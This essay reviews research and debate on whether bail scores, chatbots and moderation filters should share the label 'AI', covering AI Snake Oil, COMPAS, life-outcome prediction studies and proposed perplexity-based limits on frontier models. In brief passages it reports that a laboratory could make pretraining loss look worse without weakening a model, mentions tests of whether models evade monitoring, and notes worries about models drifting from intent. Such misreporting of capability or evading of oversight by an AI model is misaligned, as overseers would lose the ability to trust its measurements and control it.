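# Does treating predictive and generative AI as one "AI" distort public and policy debate?

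## Is AI one technology or several?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is an umbrella term for computer systems that do things people once thought only a mind could do. It covers chatbots, the software banks use to assess loan applicants, face recognition, and the filters social media companies apply to users' posts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote a book on the subject while at Princeton University, argue that these systems differ so much in performance and risk that calling them all "AI" is misleading. Others, including many economists, forecasters and heads of AI companies, treat AI as one general-purpose technology or one line of growing capability, and want policy to do the same.

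The objection to calling both predictive and generative systems "AI" rests on three claims: that the kinds of AI differ, that people confuse them, and that the confusion leads to worse policy. Each claim needs its own evidence, because technologies can differ greatly without people confusing them, and confusion in the press need not lead to bad laws. Whether AI is one technology or several bears directly on the first claim and only indirectly on the other two.

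### Three kinds, sorted mostly by use

Predictive AI estimates a future outcome, usually about a person, to guide a decision now. For example, a bank's credit model compares what the bank knows about an applicant with the records of past borrowers and returns a probability of default, which the bank uses to decide whether to lend. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request, as ChatGPT does when someone asks it for a recipe. Content moderation AI assesses whether posts break a platform's rules, for instance when a filter hides a nude photograph before any user reports it.

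Narayanan and Kapoor draw these lines mainly by what a system is for. Sorting systems by method would be difficult because a chatbot also predicts. It runs on a large language model, which has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Mathematically, the credit model and the chatbot both turn inputs into probabilities learned from past data, but they differ in what the probability is about and how it is used. The bank estimates how likely a future event is for a particular person, who may lose a loan because of the forecast and never learn whether it was right. The chatbot estimates which word comes next, and the user can read the resulting text and discard it.

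Kapoor also distinguishes predictive from generative AI by technology, not just by use. In Princeton Engineering's interview *‘AI Snake Oil’*, he said that within AI "the underlying technologies often have nothing to do with each other", and that predictive AI rests on decades-old tools while generative AI has improved year by year. That describes many products in service, but it is unlikely to stay accurate, because a company can use a language model to rank job applicants, and a platform can use one to judge posts. In those cases, predictive and generative AI differ only in how they are used.

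### From a 2019 lecture to *AI Snake Oil*

The argument began with a lecture that Narayanan gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019. His main target was hiring software. *AI Scams Are the Point*, The New Republic's review of the later book, recounts that applicants could change their scores by padding a résumé with keywords or by wearing a scarf or glasses in a video interview. Narayanan's slides already sorted AI into three groups, but they differed from today's three. He thought perception, such as face recognition and the reading of medical scans, was making real and rapid progress. He considered automated judgment, such as detecting spam and hate speech, imperfect but improving, but thought predicting social outcomes, such as who will reoffend, was fundamentally dubious. The groups have since changed to include generative AI, but the assessment of predicting people's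 lives remains the same.

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) opens with a world where people have only the word "vehicle" for cars, bikes, buses and spacecraft. They argue furiously over whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers ring their vehicle dealer to ask when the faster models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because buyers cannot tell what to believe. Each part of the story corresponds to a different fault in talk about AI: people argue about different technologies without realising it, they credit one kind of AI with progress made in another, and bad products benefit from the reputation of good ones.

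The analogy is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. The trouble in the imaginary world comes from lacking words like "car" and "bicycle", and having the word "vehicle" does no harm in itself. Real languages have all three, and lawmakers find "vehicle" useful for speed limits and insurance.

*Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online* (2024), a newsletter guide to the book's chapters, defines "snake oil" as AI that does not work and perhaps cannot. It places most snake oil in predictive AI, which it says "often does not work at all", and predicts little improvement. One reason it gives is missing information. In its example, a risk tool must give three defendants the same score because they have the same age, number of past offences and family history, even though one is deeply remorseful, another is innocent, and the third cannot wait to finish the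 job. Another reason is that people respond to the forecast. A proposal to allocate kidneys by how long each recipient would live after the transplant would have discouraged patients from looking after their kidneys, because it rewarded those whose kidneys failed young. Patients and doctors noticed this during consultations, and the planners dropped the idea.

The book also describes a 2013 plan by the insurer Allstate to set prices in Maryland with a model that would have steeply raised rates for a list of customers in which people over 62 were overrepresented. Maryland rejected the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the new prices would probably have increased revenue, so the model may well have done what Allstate wanted. Their objection is moral, and it would stand even if the predictions were perfect. The case against predictive AI therefore includes two objections, one about accuracy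 and one about how institutions treat people based on forecasts, and better models would answer only the first.

The book is less critical of generative AI. It calls the technology's progress "genuine and remarkable" and its products immature, unreliable and prone to misuse, and it is cautiously optimistic about the long run. A separate chapter on content moderation gives seven reasons why better AI alone will not solve platforms' problems. The book therefore compares where each kind of AI stands and which of its faults engineers can fix, and these claims can be tested separately for each kind.

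### Critics who go further

Some critics object to the term "AI" even when it is divided into three categories. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is a marketing term that doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies. They want people to name the task a machine automates, such as transcription or image production. They also reject the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor make for generative AI. In their view, a chatbot's fluent text tempts people to see a mind where there is none.

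Timnit Gebru, who founded the institute where Hanna works, criticizes a different term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means a system that could do most of what people can do. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she argued that nobody can properly test such a system for safety because nobody can specify what it is supposed to do, whereas a bridge or a drug has a stated purpose to test against. This objection has held up better than the charge of incoherence. General models have become good at a great many tasks, which makes it harder to say that "AI" refers to nothing in their case but also makes the models harder to test.

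Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic case against the word "AI" in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a study of the systems grouped together as "military AI": software that sifts intelligence, software that nominates targets, autonomous weapons, swarms, logistics planning and office paperwork. An objection to one of these often doesn't apply to another. For example, the worry that an officer will defer too readily to a machine's recommendation applies to target lists, but is barely relevant to a weapon that operates with no officer in the loop. They conclude that nobody should discuss, criticise or regulate "AI" as such, even within one field.

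Their own paper shows how hard this is to carry through. One of their examples, Palantir's MetaConstellation, combines models that recognise vehicles in satellite images, models that read text, fixed rules that trigger alerts, and an interface that answers questions in plain English. A regulator who wanted to classify it as a single kind would have to choose among these. Even a finer list of systems would rarely settle whether a use is permissible, because, as Wood and colleagues concede, that depends on context, which they set aside for reasons of length.

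A review in The New Republic makes a related complaint from the left. The reviewer accepts that the industry has taught the public to use one term for wildly different things, and finds the book's way of sorting them clarifying. But the reviewer says the book focuses on whether a tool works and neglects who controls it and for what purpose. Police forces and border agencies, the reviewer argues, buy predictive systems because the systems serve their purposes whether or not the predictions are accurate. The reviewer also objects that the book's history of the field leaves out its military patrons. The US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958, and the Central Intelligence Agency used it to look for military targets.

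This criticism is somewhat unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor. Their Allstate example is about exactly such a conflict of interest, and they also discuss AI that does harm when it works well, such as face recognition for mass surveillance. But the criticism does show that we need to ask whom a system works for, as well as whether it works. We can't answer the first question by dividing AI into predictive, generative and moderation systems.

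### The case for one category

Many economists consider AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that AI makes prediction cheap. By prediction they mean using available information to produce missing information. On that definition, a credit score, a translation and a diagnosis from a scan are the same good. When prediction gets cheaper, businesses use more of it, including for problems nobody had thought of as prediction before, and the things used with it, such as data and human judgment, become more valuable.

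This account groups predictive and generative AI together, while Narayanan and Kapoor separate them. Both views can be right because the first concerns the price of predictions and the second concerns their accuracy, and a forecast of who will commit a crime can be cheap but inaccurate.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects a smaller payoff from AI than enthusiasts do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of economic tasks that AI could profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14 percent. He estimated that productivity would rise by roughly 0.66 percent over the whole decade, which is small for a technology that enthusiasts compare to electricity. His inputs came from studies of early chatbots and image recognition, so the figure is a poor guide to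 the effects of 2026 models. His method is still instructive because it treats AI as a collection of tasks, each with its own saving, so the total depends on details that a single label hides.

Forecasters and safety researchers have a different reason for thinking of AI as one thing. They track general capability because they fear what a sufficiently capable system might do, regardless of its intended purpose. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a single line of increasingly capable models, each of which speeds up the research that leads to the next. The scenario would be implausible if progress in coding, mathematics and planning came from unrelated technologies.

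There is evidence that treating predictive and generative AI as one "AI" does not distort debate. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, which is only useful if models that do better on some tests tend to do better on the others. It finds that the best models improve each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It also dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, around the time when laboratories turned to models that reason at length before they answer.

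Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can measure intelligence on a single dimension. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, counters that intelligence can have many dimensions and still be ranked, since a human is plainly smarter than a mouse. It also questions whether AI should be grouped with electricity, arguing that every earlier technology helped people think or act, whereas AI imitates thinking and so deserves a new category.

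Many safety researchers divide AI into narrow systems, which do one job, and general ones. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, for example, urges governments in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to stop the development of systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and to welcome powerful tools that lack that combination. This division differs from the one in *AI Snake Oil*. A bail score, among the weakest products in the field, and a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, among the most successful, both count as narrow. A chatbot and an agent that writes software both count as general. Neither division is the single correct one, because *AI Snake Oil* addresses decisions that institutions already make with bad tools, while the safety researchers are worried about losing control of good ones.

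### A single yardstick

Leaders of AI companies most readily describe AI as a single capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful", without saying which systems. On 30 November 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

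A limit on AI's intelligence needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as calling its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower score is better. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely words.

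*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), supplied the theory behind the choice and is the boldest statement of the one-technology view. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques harness one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, although from afar they look like a diverse set of techniques for particular abilities. He suggests that laboratories agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity "and other measurements" until they can better understand and monitor their models.

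He released loss figures for 13 OpenAI models with the proposal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They also note that OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own codebase, which is a fairly narrow sample for a measure of general intelligence.

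Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and a flawed basis for a limit. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning it then practises solving problems and receives rewards for success. Loss registers only the pretraining. The figures he used, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported, set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's scale:

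| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with nearly the same loss differ by 22 points, and a cap on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked the more capable o3. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Kaplan also objected that a laboratory could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He added that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models drift from what people intend.

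Outsiders had already raised some of these problems. David Manheim pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the perplexity per piece and makes a direct comparison meaningless (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Zvi Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's loss had barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite large gains in that period (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz and Ajeya Cotra of METR still welcomed the figures as worth tracking.

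Kaplan has the better argument about loss, and his table also weakens the easy reply about the human and the mouse. Ranking two systems is simple when one is ahead on everything, but GPT-4.5 and o3 change places depending on the measure. Still, Kaplan and Pachocki both treat AI as one category. The measures Kaplan would use instead, Faisal reports, include another single number for capability, taken after all training is complete, as well as tests of whether models can evade monitoring and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Neither man's scale suits a bank's credit model, which has no perplexity on text and would score nothing on a general test. The two companies use "AI" to mean frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The case for a single technology is strong for that class of system, but it gives no reason to extend the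 category to risk scores.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

On 10 November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation whose first principle is that they consider advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology". This appeared to reverse the position Narayanan and Kapoor had taken in their book *AI Snake Oil*, but their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, had already compared AI with electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the book dealt with present and near-term effects, while the later project looks at the medium term. The project's central idea is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many points at which institutions can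 shape the outcome.

This agrees with the book on the main point. Calling something a general-purpose technology means that it has many applications, which doesn't imply that any given application is sound. Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine, and they use the comparison as a reason to stop talking about AI in general. A government that classed electricity as one technology would still write separate rules for power stations and toasters. An emphasis on deployment also supports treating applications separately, since a hiring tool and a chatbot differ most in how they are deployed.

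The fit is weaker in two places. Kapoor's 2024 remark that the technologies grouped under "AI" often have nothing to do with each other cannot be true if they all belong to a single general-purpose technology. The word "advanced" in the 2026 statement removes this conflict if it excludes the decades-old formulas behind most risk scores. The 2025 essay uses "AI" throughout without that qualifier. In one passage, quoted at length in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, it uses social media recommender systems as evidence of how much hand-written code AI products in general will continue to need. The vehicle analogy was meant to make readers suspicious of such inferences from one kind of AI to another.

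## Risk scores, content moderation and language models: how far do they differ?

Much of the case that predictive AI works badly rests on a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, including Narayanan, describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The contest used data from a study of several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. By 2017 other researchers could use the data up to age nine, but not yet the data for age 15, so the organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship and any eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The 160 teams that sent in valid entries had 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, along with the true outcomes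 for half of them. The organisers scored the entries on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

They reported the results as R-squared, which compares a model's errors with the errors from giving everyone the average outcome:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 percent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and at 0.05 it is 2.5 percent smaller.

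Sophisticated methods hardly improved the predictions. The organisers built a simple regression from the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measurement of the outcome or a closely related measure. It did only slightly worse than the winning entries and beat many of the others. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that they had all reached the same limit.

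To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They split prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error arises when children with identical data turn out differently, like the three defendants in *AI Snake Oil*, and only new data or a different question can reduce it. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for children with the same data, and better methods or more cases can reduce it. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy the researchers call Charles. He got 1.75 because he was attending school online that term from the basement, where he played video games. A girl they call Bella began to struggle after her father died. Both events happened after age nine, so no survey question at that age could have captured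 them.

Six outcomes are a small sample, and the organisers warned that others might be easier to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, therefore tested 484 outcomes for the same children, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were far more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married (0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But a regression on a single variable usually did almost as well as the chosen model. For height, the child's sex and height at age nine were enough.

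Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods, so their result leaves open whether language models would do better. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, report a Dutch contest that tested this. Researchers had to predict which adults would have a child within three years, and some teams had government records covering the whole population. The best model using those records found 64 percent of the people who had a child, and 55 percent of the people it picked out did have one. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages, was 0.59. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.57. Luck explains part of the shortfall. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chances of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure and found that these alone would limit even an ideal model to an F1 score between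 0.88 and 0.96. The rest of the gap is large and could come from poor data, poor methods or other kinds of luck.

The most encouraging result for language models comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which wrote out the lives of about 65,000 Germans as text and fine-tuned a language model on them. The model predicted the next event in a person's life correctly 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for the best older method. It predicted both the event and the person's age correctly 35.3 percent of the time, compared with 15.0 percent. The gain in timing is large, but some of these events are much easier to predict than which of two similar applicants will repay a loan. The end of military service, for example, almost always follows its start.

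### COMPAS and the coin flip

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. *AI Snake Oil* describes it as only slightly better than a coin flip because, when one of two defendants was rearrested and the other was not, COMPAS gave the rearrested defendant the higher risk rating 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

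The 63.6 percent figure comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica got it after sorting defendants into low, medium and high risk, which ignores differences within each band. With the full scores from 1 to 10 it got 66.4 percent, and the vendor's own study reported 68 percent. All three figures are below the 70 percent that the vendor described as satisfactory. The vendor later insisted that COMPAS does meet that standard, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

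That article was about an experiment reported in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018). Online volunteers who read short descriptions of real defendants predicted who would reoffend about as accurately as COMPAS. A formula with two inputs was also nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result. They then made the task more like a judge's. Dressel and Farid had told volunteers after every guess whether they were right, which judges rarely learn, and almost half of the defendants in their study had reoffended. Lin and colleagues removed the feedback and asked about violent crime, for which police had rearrested only 11 percent of defendants. The volunteers' accuracy fell to 60 percent, while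 COMPAS reached 89 percent.

That comparison makes COMPAS look better than it should, because anyone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested would also have scored 89 percent. Rankings are more informative. In another dataset, with fuller descriptions of each person, 58 percent of those who returned to prison were in the half of the group that volunteers considered riskiest, while 74 percent were in the half rated riskiest by the LSI-R, a rival risk tool. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new findings. Neither experiment tested judges, but the second gives good reason to doubt that risk tools are generally no better than untrained people.

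### Why an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan, make a broader argument against predictive optimization, their name for using machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They found 47 examples and examined eight influential ones, including the hiring platform HireVue, COMPAS and a tool for choosing which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They judged that all eight had the same seven flaws, though some of the evidence was circumstantial. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, meaning that a developer must show how a system avoids the flaws before anyone should accept it.

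Limited accuracy is only one of the seven problems. Another is that a decision based on a prediction can change the outcome. A judge who sees a high risk score may set a high bail, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail makes people more likely to reoffend. Even an accurate score could therefore lead the judge to increase the risk.

A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. The health company Optum sold a tool that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. People with poor access to doctors cost less without being any healthier, so the tool would have missed some of the sickest patients even if it had predicted costs perfectly. Models can also fail in places that differ from those where their data was collected. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, another tool for pretrial decisions, on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions.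 In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

These examples justify asking developers for evidence, but they don't establish how often predictive tools fail, because the researchers chose the eight cases for their impact rather than at random. In the researchers' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* suggests that the entire category is probably flawed in similar ways. That is a plausible guess, but it goes beyond the study.

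### Compared with human judgment

Several reviewers of *AI Snake Oil* think it holds predictive AI to the wrong standard. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that someone has to decide who gets parole or an intensive-care bed, and that people make those decisions inconsistently and with biases that are hard to detect. Researchers found that Optum's tool underestimated the needs of Black patients, and largely removed the bias by changing what the tool predicted. Inzlicht doubts that anyone could correct a doctor so easily. The economist Jason Furman similarly complains in his review that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise bail algorithms without comparing them with judges who have little time and information.

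Jason Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor’s AI Snake Oil*, shows that even the Fragile Families results could be useful. An R² of 0.2 means a correlation of about 0.45 between predicted and actual outcomes. Suppose a school can help a tenth of its students and wants to reach the tenth who need it most. Choosing at random would find 10 percent of them, while choosing the students with the highest predicted risk would find almost 30 percent, assuming predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve.

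The model nearly triples the school's success in finding the students it is looking for, but still misses most of them. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. Offering tutoring to a student who doesn't need it wastes some money, while jailing a defendant who would have committed no crime does serious harm. The benefit also shrinks quickly as accuracy falls. Under the same assumptions, a model with an R-squared of 0.03, the median in the 484-outcome study, would find only about 16 percent of those students.

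R-squared can also make a useful model look bad when the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event, as Collins points out. Suppose landlords evict 6 percent of families, and a model correctly identifies a tenth of families whose risk is 24 percent, while the rest have a risk of 4 percent. Knowing which families face six times the risk of the others would help a charity, yet the model's R-squared would be only about 0.06.

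The best-known evidence that an algorithm could outperform judges is a 2018 study of bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Lundberg and colleagues report its estimate that replacing judges with a machine-learning model could reduce the number of people detained before trial by 40 percent, with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. The estimate depends on what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. It also assumes that the model replaces judges, but in practice judges usually see a score and can ignore it.

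Evidence from predictive tools in use is mixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a review by Liu, Raji and colleagues including Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Predicting which students are at risk helps them only if someone acts on the prediction, and the programme also gave students advice, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts found weak effects or none. In hospitals, one tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, coincided with a fall in deaths. A more widely used tool, from the company Epic, missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients.

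The reviewers are right that human judgment is the proper comparison and that *AI Snake Oil* gives it too little weight. But their argument supports a particular product only if someone has compared that product with the people it replaces. In hiring, that evidence is missing. Vendors commission audits for bias, but Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its scores predict job performance. Narayanan concedes that traditional interviews don't work very well either.

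Collins would often prefer a simple, public rule, such as a bail score using only age and past offences. That fits the evidence better than abandoning prediction or buying a complicated product. A clerk could work out such a score on paper, which also weakens the connection between predictive AI and recent progress in AI.

### Content moderation

Content moderation is harder to evaluate than either bail scores or chatbots. Court records eventually show whether police arrested a defendant again, but no later event shows whether a platform should have removed a post. That depends on the platform's rules, which the platform can change.

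This is why better AI would solve only part of the problem. In their chapter on moderation, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Facebook both removes acceptable posts and leaves up harmful ones. They also describe its difficulties in Ethiopia, where people speak more than 80 languages and moderators have to handle rare events with grave consequences. Furman, reviewing their book, objects that most of this concerns human judgment and has little to do with AI. He is largely right, but his point supports their conclusion. If people disagree about what a platform should allow, a more accurate filter will only enforce one side's answer more consistently.

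Language models could help with some of these problems more than others. A model that reads many languages makes it cheaper to moderate posts in small ones, and a platform can give it a written policy without first collecting thousands of labelled examples, though the platform still has to decide what the policy should be. Claims that such models outperform human moderators need careful reading, because accuracy here usually means agreement with labels the company chose. A convincing independent test would need a sample of real posts, including posts the system left up, and reviewers who know the language and local politics. It would also have to count wrongful removals separately from missed violations, since a platform can reduce either one by accepting more of the other.

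### Language models that make or shape predictions

Language models now do work that other kinds of AI once did in several fields, including content moderation and hiring. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who use generative AI. The recruiters believed that they made the final decisions, but language models were helping to write job requirements, draw up criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. A model used in this way can influence who gets hired without scoring anyone. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency.

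A language model may read a résumé far better than older software does and still be unable to predict how well the applicant will do the job, because the résumé may not contain that information. Liu, Raji and colleagues therefore apply their framework to any system that informs an institution's decisions about people, whether it uses an old statistical formula or generative AI.

Language models have become much better at forecasting public events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

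This doesn't refute the claim that individual lives are hard to predict. Someone forecasting an election can read polls and news until shortly before the vote, while the Fragile Families teams had to predict six years ahead with no information about the years in between. A tie with professionals also doesn't show how often either side is right. COMPAS, for example, tied with untrained volunteers when both were wrong about a third of the time.

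Weather forecasters also have the advantage of knowing the physics, measuring the atmosphere constantly and finding out within days whether they were right. Unlike a bail decision, which can alter a defendant's life, a forecast doesn't affect the weather. AI as Normal Technology makes the same distinction between progress in weather forecasting and predictions about people.

Still, these successes make it hard to treat predictive AI as a single class. Storm forecasts and bail scores both estimate a future outcome to guide a decision, but storm forecasts work far better. Accuracy varies widely even among predictions about people. The same methods, applied to the same survey, predicted household income far better than most of the other 483 outcomes.

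## Does the single word mislead the press and the public?

Storm forecasts work far better than bail scores. That would matter little if everyone judged the two separately, but critics of the single word "AI" say that people don't. They argue that people transfer beliefs from one kind of AI to another, so that someone impressed by a chatbot trusts a hiring tool too much. They also argue that talk of frontier models crowds out discussion of the systems that employers, courts and police already use. This second problem can arise without any confusion, because a minister who knows that a bail score isn't a frontier model can still spend all her time on frontier models.

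### What changes when only the name changes

*Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments that directly tested the effect of terms such as "AI" by changing the term and nothing else. In the first, each of 397 participants saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated the thing it referred to on five-point scales. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 for competence, compared with 3.44 for "sophisticated statistical model". It also scored higher than most other terms for human-like qualities such as having intentions. But "computer" scored at least as high for competence, at 4.23.

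The same participants then compared the system with a human at 13 tasks. Their ratings differed greatly between tasks but did not change significantly with the system's name. On a scale where 3 meant "as good as a human", the estimated rating for "artificial intelligence" was about 3.8 at predicting the weather, 2.6 at predicting whether an offender would reoffend, and 2.1 at evaluating a job interview. People given only that term still rated weather forecasts well above crime predictions, as the evidence on accuracy suggests they should. Langer and colleagues caution that asking for a comparison with humans may have hidden some effect of the name.

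The second experiment, with 622 participants, put the names into a story about an employee called Chris. In one version, a system in a factory assigns Chris to check a machine part. In the other, a system in a call centre evaluates his work by analysing recordings of his calls. Some participants read that a human manager made the decision. Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7:

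| Who or what decides | Trust in evaluating Chris | Trust in assigning Chris work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

Calling the call-centre system a statistical model instead of AI raised trust by about 1.2 points, while keeping the name "AI" and changing the task raised it by about 2.5 points. Ratings of fairness followed a similar pattern, but the name had no effect on a longer set of questions about procedural justice, such as whether Chris could appeal. No name was reassuring in general, since the system called a "statistical model" earned the most trust in the call centre and the least in the factory.

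These results don't fit very well with Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that bad products benefit from the reputation of good ones, because the name "AI" made people trust a questionable product less. Participants seem to have thought of AI as capable without wanting it to judge a worker. However, the experiments predate ChatGPT and measured opinions rather than behavior.

*The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) addressed both gaps by comparing "algorithm" with "chatbot" and measuring whether people took the advice. In the first study, 115 participants said whose advice they would prefer on stock prices and on romantic attraction. In the second, 568 participants received advice under a randomly chosen name, and the researchers recorded how far each person moved towards it. Despite years of experience with chatbots, participants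 preferred advice from an "algorithm" and followed it more, whether the task was objective or subjective.

Neither pair of experiments tests whether success with chatbots raises trust in risk scores. Researchers could show some people a chatbot performing well, then ask everyone how much they trust a bail score, described to half of them as "AI" and to the other half as a "statistical formula". If the demonstration raised trust mainly among those who read "AI", the shared word would be misleading them in the way critics fear.

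The closest evidence on whether people carry over judgments from one AI system to another concerns failures. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on errors in government services such as disability and unemployment benefits. Participants who learned of an algorithm's failure generalised it to another algorithm more than those who learned of a person's failure generalised it to another person. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all much alike, although agencies develop some themselves and buy others from different companies.

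This is good evidence that people lump systems together, but doing so made them more suspicious rather than more trusting. The same thing happened when the descriptions used the word "algorithm", so replacing "AI" with another broad term might not help.

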